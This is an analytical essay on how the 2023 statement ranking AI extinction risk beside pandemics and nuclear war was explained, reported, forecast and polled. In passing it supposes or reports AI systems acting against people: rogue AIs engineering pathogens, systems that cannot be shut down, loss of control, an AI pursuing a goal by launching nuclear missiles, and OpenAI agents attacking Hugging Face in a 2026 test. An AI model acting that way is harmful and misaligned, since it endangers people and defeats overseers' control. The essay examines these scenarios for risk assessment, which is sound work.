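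The stronger version was also easier to attack. RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* collects responses from academics at the Australian university to the Center, which it describes as "likening AI risks to pandemics and nuclear war". Matt Duckham, a professor there, called it "simply absurd" to compare AI with truly existential threats such as climate change, war and pandemics. His colleague Lisa Given argued that a highly speculative risk doesn't compare with real and immediate ones. Both objections dispute that the risks are equal in magnitude. They would count against the priority claim only if the speculative risk were also too unlikely to deserve much effort, and neither professor tried to show that in any detail.

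Duckham did offer one argument that would rule out every mechanism. He described the technology as "just statistical models of word frequencies", which couldn't exterminate anyone. But we can't tell what people can build with a model just from a description of how it works, and the signatories were worried about future systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 are also hard to reconcile with Duckham's description.

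### Filling in the cause

Roose said that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how" AI would disrupt whole societies. CBS News similarly noted that the statement's signatories had not explained how AI might become an existential threat. It then turned immediately to an email from Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director.

Hendrycks wrote that there were "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", and CBS reported three. Malicious people could use AI to design "novel bioweapons more lethal than natural pandemics". They could also deliberately release a rogue AI that tries to harm humanity. If it were capable enough, it might endanger society as a whole. The third pathway is slower and doesn't require malice. People automate more and more of the economy to stay competitive, and they come to rely on AI systems to cope with a world that moves too fast for them. Eventually it might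 be impossible to shut the systems down, and humanity could lose control over its own future.

In the first example, the pandemic is clearly a mechanism. The other two would still be possible even if AI could never help anyone make a pathogen. Hendrycks was therefore not claiming that the danger was mainly biological, although a reader who saw only his first example could easily think so.

Hendrycks also claimed less than the article's structure suggests. CBS raised the question of how AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the passages it quoted are about societal-scale risks, which need not cause extinction, and none of the three examples ends in extinction. CBS did not print the question it asked him, so he may have been answering a different question from the one the article raised.

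Other reporters found an explanation elsewhere. BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* used the Center's website, as did *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023), a PA news agency explainer that the British radio station LBC published. DW used an article that the Center had posted about Yoshua Bengio's views. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* reused the email to CBS and added the views of two other commentators.

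| Report | Source of the explanation | Dangers it mentions | Names a biological weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Hendrycks's email | Bioweapons, a rogue AI released on purpose, gradual dependence | Yes |
| The Week | The same email and two commentators | Bioweapons, a rogue AI released on purpose, hacking, an AI that misinterprets its task | Yes |
| BBC | The Center's website | Chemical weapons, misinformation, power in fewer hands, dependence | No |
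| LBC | The Center's website | Chemical weapons, aerial combat, AI with the wrong values, dependence, deception | No |
| DW | The Center's article on Bengio | Malicious instructions, badly specified goals, harmful subgoals, selfish AI systems | No |

Only the two reports that used the email named a biological weapon. Loss of control was at least as common an explanation. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened with the need to ensure that AI models don't "take control over humans or destroy the world", and Star-Advertiser's *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say* described worries about systems "outsmarting humans and running wild". Reporters mostly supplied missing causes other than an AI-made plague, so the press as a whole did not turn the comparison with pandemics into a prediction of one.

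Several of these causes don't explain extinction. PA asked, "How could AI lead to human extinction?" and began its answer with new chemical weapons and improved aerial combat. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, and no air force could find and kill eight billion people. PA had taken its answer from a list of what might go wrong with AI in general. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* made the distinction PA had missed by listing weaponisation, misinformation, bias and cyberattacks as risks other than extinction.

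*The Week* did the same to Hendrycks's email. Under a headline about human extinction, it presented his bioweapon as "one plausible scenario" and left out the gradual dependence he had also described. The omission makes Hendrycks seem to expect some kind of attack. *The Week* also retold a story from the science writer Tom Chivers about an AI that sets out to rid the world of cancer and does so by launching nuclear missiles at everyone who might get it. The article thus presented pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers the signatories had ranked beside AI, as ways for AI to kill people.

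### What the organisers contributed

Hendrycks and his colleagues began to give disease a more prominent place, though he isn't responsible for what *The Week* left out. In May, judging by the BBC and PA reports, the Center's website used chemical weapons as its example of weaponisation. DailyAI went through the eight risks on that page and noted that weaponisation came first and that the page had received remarkably little discussion.

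Two issues after its newsletter on the statement, the Center for AI Safety asked "why exactly is AI such a risk?" in *AI Safety Newsletter #11*. The answer starts with malicious people, and its first example is that ChatGPT could already give detailed instructions for creating a pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The rest covers competition between companies and countries, accidents, and loss of control. Engineering new pandemics is again the first example of malicious use in *AI Risk*, on a later version of the Center's website.

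The claim about ChatGPT was premature if it meant a beginner could follow the instructions. Two years later, in the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, novices with much better chatbots were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. But when people asked the Center why AI was dangerous, they now heard about a pathogen first, and the order of the examples probably mattered more to the general public than the accuracy of the first one.

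The organisers and reporters both contributed to the confusion. The organisers published a sentence about extinction that mentioned pandemics but gave no cause, and when CBS got in touch, Hendrycks offered a bioweapon as his first example. Reporters were right to ask how extinction would happen, but they mistakenly printed answers about what could go wrong with AI as explanations of how everyone would die.

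### Critics who asked for a route

Some critics supplied a mechanism themselves. Lazar and colleagues admitted that "risks from AI" was ambiguous but took it to imply an autonomous rogue agent. They then objected that the signatories had overlooked people who use AI negligently or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to be the first to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do. Hendrycks's bioweapon example involves such a human, so they agreed with him on this point more than they realised. A *Noema* article co-written by the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar also took the threat to be a rogue superintelligence, and warned that focusing on it could distract regulators and the public from more pressing work.

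Lazar and colleagues argue that if the signatories believe existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories think the danger is further away, Lazar and colleagues say more urgent harms should come first. This is an objection to the priority claim, not to any of the mechanisms. It also overlooks people who don't know how far away the danger is and want to prepare. Dario Amodei seems to have been one of them, since he signed in 2023, kept building models and argued for slowing down in 2026.

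In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, asked most directly for a mechanism. He supported reducing any risk and was prepared to work on it himself, but he thought such wording was bound to cause alarm and should be more specific about the concerns behind it. Of the dangers on the Center's list, he found only weaponisation plausible as a route to extinction.

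He was asking for an explanation, so he did not refute the priority claim or any particular mechanism. But he showed that most of the items on the Center's list could not justify the word "extinction". His exception for weapons is a little generous, because the ones the BBC and PA found on the list were chemical weapons and fighter aircraft. A disease is a much better candidate for causing extinction, since it can spread without further help from whoever released it.

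A request like Cristianini's also favours answers that are easy to explain. Most people understand how a virus kills. In David Krueger's gradual scenario, by contrast, people lose their jobs, then their influence and eventually the means to live, and no single event kills them. Someone who has to name a definite route in one sentence will probably choose the virus, whether or not it is the most likely way for AI to cause extinction.

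Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, spent months trying to find out how people thought AI could cause human extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, a June 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers, he wrote that he respected many of the signatories and saw risks such as bias, job losses and concentrated power, but did not understand how AI could lead to extinction (Ng, 2023). Because people he admired disagreed with him, he felt responsible for making sure he wasn't missing something. He arranged to speak to several people who might be able to explain it, and asked readers to suggest others.

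By the end of October, Ng had some answers, which he reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023). The people he asked feared, for example, that someone malicious would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system would inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He compared disproving them to proving that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

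Ng didn't report whom he asked or how many people gave each answer. But when he asked for a mechanism, he heard about a bioweapon and a form of loss of control, much as CBS had.

Both answers are vague, but people can make the bioweapon scenario more precise by breaking it into steps and testing whether AI helps with each one, as researchers later did in Cambridge. The inadvertent extinction is harder to make precise because the people who fear it are thinking of systems that don't exist yet.

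Ng treated the two separately in a later letter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng), which he wrote after speaking at a US Senate forum. He had tested the accidental version on GPT-4. He gave the model a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and pointed out that humans are the biggest cause of them. However he phrased the request, the model never called the function and instead proposed options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that there was a vanishingly small probability of an AI wiping us out by accident while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal.

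One model's good behavior is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. In the test, GPT-4 would not take one obviously terrible option, but the people Ng disagreed with were mostly worried about much more capable later models.

He took the bioweapon more seriously, calling deliberate harm the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. But he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge effect on the whole process of planning, experiments, manufacturing and attack. He based his argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole job speeds up when one part of it does. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

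1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI helps with only 10 percent of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes the whole job 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times faster, because at least 90 percent of the effort remains.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that the attacker could do every step anyway, given enough time. If he would normally fail at one step, help with that step can greatly raise his chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes five steps, and that he has a 90 percent chance at each of the first four but only a 1 percent chance at the fifth. His chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7 percent. If AI raised his chance at the fifth step to 50 percent, his overall chance would be about 33 percent, fifty times as high.

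Experiments are needed to determine whether AI removes an obstacle like that. The Cambridge trial gives Ng some support, at least for novices using the chatbots of mid-2025. Ng does not seem to have dismissed the mechanism entirely, however. He thought AI might help attackers a great deal if it revealed procedures that were not public, and he suggested keeping such material out of the training data. He also wanted companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more rigorously.

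At most, Ng's arguments weaken two mechanisms. They don't rule out every mechanism, and he conceded that he couldn't prove a negative. His arguments do bear on the priority claim, because anyone who wants governments to act on a risk has to show that it is likely enough to matter, not just that it could happen.

Ng also said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt (SiliconANGLE, 2023). This might explain why some executives signed, but not why so many academics did. The danger could also be real even if companies have a selfish reason to publicise it.

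### Whether a danger needs a known route

One reply to Cristianini and Ng is that a risk can be credible before anyone knows how the harm would happen. A month before the statement, an AI researcher made this kind of argument in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), which points out that human intelligence let us outcompete other species for resources, driving many to extinction, and suggests that AI could do the same to us. This is also an analogy, but with extinct animals instead of pandemics. It doesn't specify a weapon, and doesn't need to, because humans wiped out different species in very different ways, often without meaning to.

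The Center's *AI Risk* page gives the historical example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). People considered them safe and used them in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, and they did harm for decades before scientists discovered that they deplete the ozone layer.

The CFC case shows that a technology can be dangerous in ways nobody knows about, but not that any particular technology is. In 1960 nobody had reason to single out CFCs from hundreds of other new chemicals, and governments did not agree on a treaty to restrict them until 1987, after scientists had worked out the mechanism and measured the damage. The Center for AI Safety uses the case to argue for introducing new technology cautiously and testing it for longer. The case supports that argument quite well, but it is much weaker support for making one unexplained danger a global priority.

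Smoking is a better example for this purpose. By the 1950s, studies had shown that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, and this was a good reason to quit long before biologists understood how smoke causes tumours. But those researchers could count deaths from lung cancer, and there can be no such statistics for human extinction.

Without a specific mechanism, the case rests on general premises: that AI systems will become much more capable than people, that their goals will conflict with ours and that we won't be able to correct them. Someone who accepts all three doesn't need to know how AI would cause extinction, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner has seen the grandmaster's record and knows that she is trying to win, whereas experts disagree about how capable AI systems will become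 and what goals they will have. The missing mechanism is therefore not a decisive objection if the premises are well supported. Ng's comparison with aliens is unfair because nobody has ever detected an alien, while several companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI.

After Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question, and three said no. Its introduction noted that there was still no consensus on "if and how" AI might cause extinction.

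### Two answers from Axios

In July 2026, Axios reported that it privately asks almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. Hendrycks had listed this answer among several in 2023, and it now appeared to be the most common one in the industry.

That answer was about worry, however, not extinction. Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely, and the estimates it cited are for catastrophes that cause more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. It didn't name the people it had asked or say how many there were, so nobody can check how they understood the question. Some may have been comparing pathogens only with other kinds of misuse, as Amodei was when he wrote in January that biology worried him most.

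The leaders have also said some of this in public. According to the same article, Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis cosigned an open letter in June 2026 that warned of bioweapons derived from AI and called for more safeguards. The letter is good evidence of what they feared in 2026, but it doesn't show that they had a pathogen in mind when all three signed the 2023 statement, because AI models became much better at biology in the meantime.

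In September, Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* after warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, neither of whom had mentioned a disease. Like CBS three years earlier, Axios supplied the missing mechanism. It asked "how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and answered that experts generally worry about people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Biological weapons are its first example of weaponisation. They also appear under loss of control, where a rogue AI develops them "for nefarious actors", a scenario in which loss of control leads to misuse.

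Axios is more careful here than most of the coverage in 2023. It gives loss of control as much weight as misuse and admits that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It also explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. But this explanation comes well after the list of weapons, and Axios doesn't say which kind of doom each weapon could cause.

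Neither this article nor the one from July quotes anyone who expects a pathogen to kill everyone.

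## How forecasts and polls separate AI from pandemics

Forecasters usually give one probability that AI will cause human extinction and another that an engineered pandemic will. A pandemic that a terrorist engineers with AI's help fits both categories, as does one that a rogue AI engineers. Forecasters rarely say where they counted such cases, but anyone who compares or adds the two probabilities needs to know.

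### Counting the same plague twice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century and engineered pandemics a 3 percent chance. Together they seem to make 13 percent. But suppose also that half of the pandemic risk, 1.5 percentage points, comes from pathogens made with or by AI, and that she included those cases in both figures. The chance of extinction from either cause is then

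P(AI or pandemic) = P(AI) + P(pandemic) − P(both) = 10% + 3% − 1.5% = 11.5%

We subtract the 1.5 points because the sum includes them twice. That leaves three mutually exclusive possibilities: AI kills everyone without a pandemic (8.5 percent), AI and a pandemic together kill everyone (1.5 percent), or an engineered pandemic kills everyone without AI (1.5 percent).

| Where she counts the shared cases | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
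|---|---|---|---|
| Under both headings | 10% | 3% | 13%, too high |
| Under AI only | 10% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Under pandemics only | 8.5% | 3% | 11.5% |
| Under neither | 8.5% | 1.5% | 10%, too low |

Counting the shared cases under exactly one heading gives the correct total, but the comparison depends on which heading. AI looks nearly seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics if the shared cases count as AI, and less than three times as dangerous if they count as pandemics. The cases can also go uncounted if AI specialists and biologists each leave them to the other.

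Even if the overlap between the 10 and 3 percent risks is unknown, the total must be between 10 and 13 percent, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller risk. Double counting therefore makes little difference to an estimate of the overall danger when one risk is much larger than the other. It matters more to an official responsible for pandemics, since half of the pandemic risk may depend on AI.

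These figures are close to those Toby Ord gave in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Rose Hadshar, who compared several sets of estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Ord's estimates of the risk by 2120 as 10 percent for AI, 3.3 percent for engineered pathogens and 16.67 percent (1 in 6) for all causes together.

Ord's heading for AI is "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. This roughly sorts risks by who acts. A virus that an obedient chatbot designs for a terrorist would count under engineered pandemics, while the same virus designed by a rogue AI would presumably count under AI. But both are engineered, so a reader could reasonably put the rogue AI's virus under pandemics.

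Readers can't tell from his total how he handled the overlap, because it also covers nuclear war, climate change and unforeseen dangers. It also measures the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes some futures in which people survive.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants estimated dozens of risks and tried to change one another's minds. Eighty-nine were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events, and 80 were experts on particular dangers.

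The participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". For diseases, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a question about whether a genetically engineered pathogen "will be the cause of death" for more than 1 percent of humans within five years. That wording covers a pathogen made by anyone for any reason, so a virus from a rogue AI could count under both questions. The participants' written arguments mention bioweapons as one way for AI to kill everyone, along with nanobots, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains.

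The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. The specialists are AI experts in the AI column and biological risk experts in the pathogen column.

| Outcome | Group | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.8% |
| | Specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% |
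| | Specialists | 3% | 1% |

Dividing each group's extinction figures by its catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' figures imply about 1 in 80 and the biological specialists' 1 in 3. For AI, the two groups are much closer, at about 1 in 6 and 1 in 4. The widest disagreement is therefore over whether a catastrophic plague would kill everyone, which is also the step RAND's researchers had the most trouble with.

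The specialists thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. This is odd, because they were not much gloomier about the particular ways an outbreak might start. They expected slightly fewer laboratory leaks that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050 (0.5 against 0.68). They expected more biological attacks on that scale (3.4 against 2), but their median forecast for attacks that kill more than 100,000 people was zero.

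In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the specialists may have been thinking of a route that the organisers hadn't included, such as an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen. The organisers had defined a "non-state actor" as an individual, a group of individuals or an organisation, and the specialists may have assumed this excluded AIs. If so, part of their 1 percent for pathogens is also a risk from AI.

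This is hard to check. The organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they worried that written arguments might give somebody dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered them in separate surveys without giving reasons, and only seven biological specialists completed the final survey.

The superforecasters also estimated the total risk of extinction separately, which allows a rough test for double counting, since double counting would make the sum of the individual risks larger than the total. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards other than disease add up to about 0.47 percent, but they put the total at 1 percent. They may still have counted some risk twice, because medians from separate questions needn't add up and the total includes dangers that were not on the list, but any overlap is too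 small to outweigh those effects.

The results also bear on whether AI can deserve equal or higher priority even if another catastrophe is more likely. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent versus 2.13 percent). But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. In the final survey, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending money on these risks.

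Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. Predicting others' answers well may be a sign of good judgment, or only of knowing how superforecasters think.

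Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate. Their record so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 percent for engineered pathogens to the specialists' 1 percent.

The AI forecasts have further weaknesses. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. But he saw only a small part of the tournament.

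In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe and that neither moved much. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. The definition of the outcome can evidently matter as much as the cause forecasters assign to it.

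### A study with no heading for pandemics

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks from AI, so it does not compare AI with pandemics. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, and each rated only the risks within their own expertise.

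An AI-made plague could fall under several of the 24 headings. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, including developing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or an accident. "AI misalignment" covers systems with the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

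If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts see a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and a 21 percent chance from weapons and cyberattacks. As in the invented example, the chance of at least one is between the larger figure, 21.5 percent, and the sum, 42.5 percent. Adding the figures for the full list would give an impossible total, because the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, and those alone add up to at least 180 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

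The bar for "catastrophe" is also much lower here than in the tournament. An event qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. COVID-19 passed the death threshold several times over, and a cyberattack could pass the cost threshold without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions" and gives the full definition further down.

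The difference in thresholds explains much of the gap between the two sets of numbers. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35 percent, about one-sixtieth of the figure for dangerous capabilities. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the new study's threshold. AI also improved a great deal between the tournament and the new study, so some of the rise may reflect greater alarm.

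The study is useful for deciding which AI risks to work on. With what the researchers call pragmatic mitigations, the experts thought the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks would fall from 21 to 12 percent, which suggests that they consider the danger worth acting on. But the study can't show whether AI is more or less dangerous than pandemics, because the experts did not rate pandemics unrelated to AI.

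### Dividing AI risk by who is in control

A 2023 entry in an essay contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, draws the clearest line. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every economically valuable mental task as well as a human professional. The entry starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 38 percent and the chance that AI would be the cause at 46 percent:

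38% × 46% ≈ 17%

It then divides by 65 percent, an estimate of the chance that somebody develops AGI by 2070, to get the risk if that happens:

17% / 65% ≈ 26%

The remaining steps split this 26 percent by cause and by whether humanity could recover. Existential catastrophe accounts for 11.7 percentage points, with 5.7 from loss of control and 6.0 from other routes. The rest is for catastrophes from which humanity would recover.

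A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen counts among the other routes, since people still control the AI. Any catastrophe that mixes loss of control with another route counts as loss of control, so each catastrophe is counted only once. The example given is an AI with the wrong goals that damages public debate until nuclear war breaks out. By the same rule, an AI that started a pandemic for its own purposes would also count as loss of control. But the 6.0 percent also includes nuclear war and permanent dictatorship, so it isn't an estimate for AI-made plagues alone.

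However, the entry starts from a Metaculus estimate of the chance of a catastrophe due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", and a chatbot that gives a terrorist the help he asks for has arguably not failed. If the forecasters left such cases out, the entry attributed about two-thirds of the estimate to misuse and other routes, even though the estimate mostly excludes misuse.

Other Metaculus figures show how hard it is to separate these risks. In the discussion of a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often surveys opinion on AI, one reader listed Metaculus forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. They were 46 percent for AI, 31 for nuclear war, 28 for engineered pandemics, 14 for natural pandemics and 7 for climate change. These add up to 126 percent, but the total could not exceed 100 if every catastrophe had a single cause. Perhaps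 some forecasters counted AI-made plagues twice. It is just as possible that different people answered each question and nobody checked whether the answers were consistent.

### What a single choice hides

In April 2023, the month before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. In results adjusted to represent the whole country, 42 percent chose nuclear war, 8 percent a pandemic and 4 percent AI. Climate change and asteroids also ranked ahead of AI.

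In the same poll, an estimated 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, more than five times as many as chose AI as the most likely cause. Respondents could choose only one cause, so someone who thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI would choose nuclear war. The poll's team pointed out that AI could be almost everyone's second choice without this showing in the results. Respondents might also name whatever people with their politics are supposed to worry about. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and Republicans were more likely to choose nuclear war.

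A forced choice also makes anyone who fears an AI-made plague pick either pandemics or AI. The 8 percent who chose pandemics and the 4 percent who chose AI could both include such people, and the results don't separate them from people worried about bird flu or killer robots.

That same month, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens to rate nine possible causes separately. The results give a very different impression, with AI only a little behind pandemics. Sixty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, 53 percent that a pandemic would, 46 percent that AI would and 37 percent that asteroids would. Someone who fears an AI-made plague could express concern about both AI and pandemics, but this double counting is harmless because the percentages aren't meant to add up to 100.

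In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss (*British public perception of existential risks*) asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 58 percent of the public would mention climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI. When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 17 percent chose AI. Seeing AI on a list may make the idea seem more plausible, or make people less embarrassed to choose it.

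Elsey and Moss's categories for open answers make it impossible to tell how many people connect AI with disease. There was one category for AI, one for pandemics and another for man-made pandemics, which covered human experiments and bioterrorism, but none for a pandemic that AI makes or helps to make. An AI model sorted each answer into a category and a person checked the result, so "a virus invented by AI" would have ended up in one category or another, and the published figures don't show which.

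### How people read the 2023 statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 26 percent on average, but a minority with very high estimates raised that figure. The median was 15 percent and the most common answer was around 1 percent, so many of those who agreed probably thought extinction quite unlikely, which is consistent with the sentence.

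Several later surveys used the same sentence. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) put it to 273 students. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used it at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and compared the results with earlier ones, including those from a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute.

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
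|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters (YouGov) | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same people after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The audience's near-unanimity is weak evidence of public opinion, because its members had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Nate Soares, who is also one of the survey's authors. The rise from 93 to 96 percent amounts to two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 percent, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The book includes the story of Sable's plague, but the survey had no question about how AI would kill people, so we can't tell from it whether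 the audience had disease in mind.

The best evidence of how people understand the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement comes from those who rejected it. In a follow-up survey of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed with the statement and explained why in a few words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts these explanations by theme. The most common reason, given in 36 percent of explanations, was that other problems were more important. People denied that AI would cause extinction in 23.4 percent of explanations and said that AI was not a threat yet in 21.6 percent. They could give more than one reason.

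Many of them read the sentence as a ranking. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", another that it was "nothing compared to wars or pandemics", and a third that it was unfair to put AI on the same scale as major world crises. They were objecting to a claim that the dangers are equal, which the signatories hadn't made. Others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Rethink Priorities points out that people may understand the comparison in different ways, and that someone who dislikes it might still support action on AI.

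None of the comments Rethink Priorities quotes shows anyone taking the sentence to mean that AI would start a pandemic. Respondents who mention pandemics treat them as a rival danger, and those who describe what AI might do usually write about it taking over. This is some evidence that the word "pandemics" does not mislead people about the mechanism, but it is limited because Rethink Priorities analysed only comments from people who disagreed with the sentence. Someone who thought AI would cause a plague might well have agreed, and her comment would then have been left out.

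The theme of other priorities ranks first, but it appears in the answers of only about 123 people, or 11 percent of everyone surveyed, and not all of them compared AI with pandemics or nuclear war. Respondents may also have been justifying a dislike they already had. A few students in the Harvard survey also wrote about extinction. The printed comment describes AI systems that do AI research, become superhuman and take over the world, and it does not mention disease.

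### Extinction without a mechanism

Surveys of AI researchers have the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism." He also thought the scenarios were unclear about what the imagined AI could do and when, and that this vagueness distracted from more urgent problems.

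Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She thought the question deserved at least one survey, but not that it should replace every other question.

Her reply justifies finding out what researchers believe, but it doesn't answer van Erven's point about the mechanism. A better answer is that a single question about all the ways AI could cause extinction avoids double counting, because it doesn't matter whether a respondent thinks of a plague, a war or something nobody has imagined. Five separate questions would bring back the problem of adding up overlapping answers. But two researchers can both answer 5 percent while fearing different events, so the result doesn't show which defences they would want.

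Van Erven's complaint is also slightly too broad. Grace's team gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. One version specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, but not how people would die.

Adding such detail may also distort people's estimates. In the 2022 round of the survey, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction from AI advances in general and 10 percent for extinction from an inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, and the difference may be due to chance. But it fits the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

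YouGov found something similar. Only 43 percent of its respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about AI or a pandemic causing it. This suggests that naming a vivid mechanism, such as a plague, could raise people's estimates without giving them new evidence. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, though, because concern is not the same as probability.

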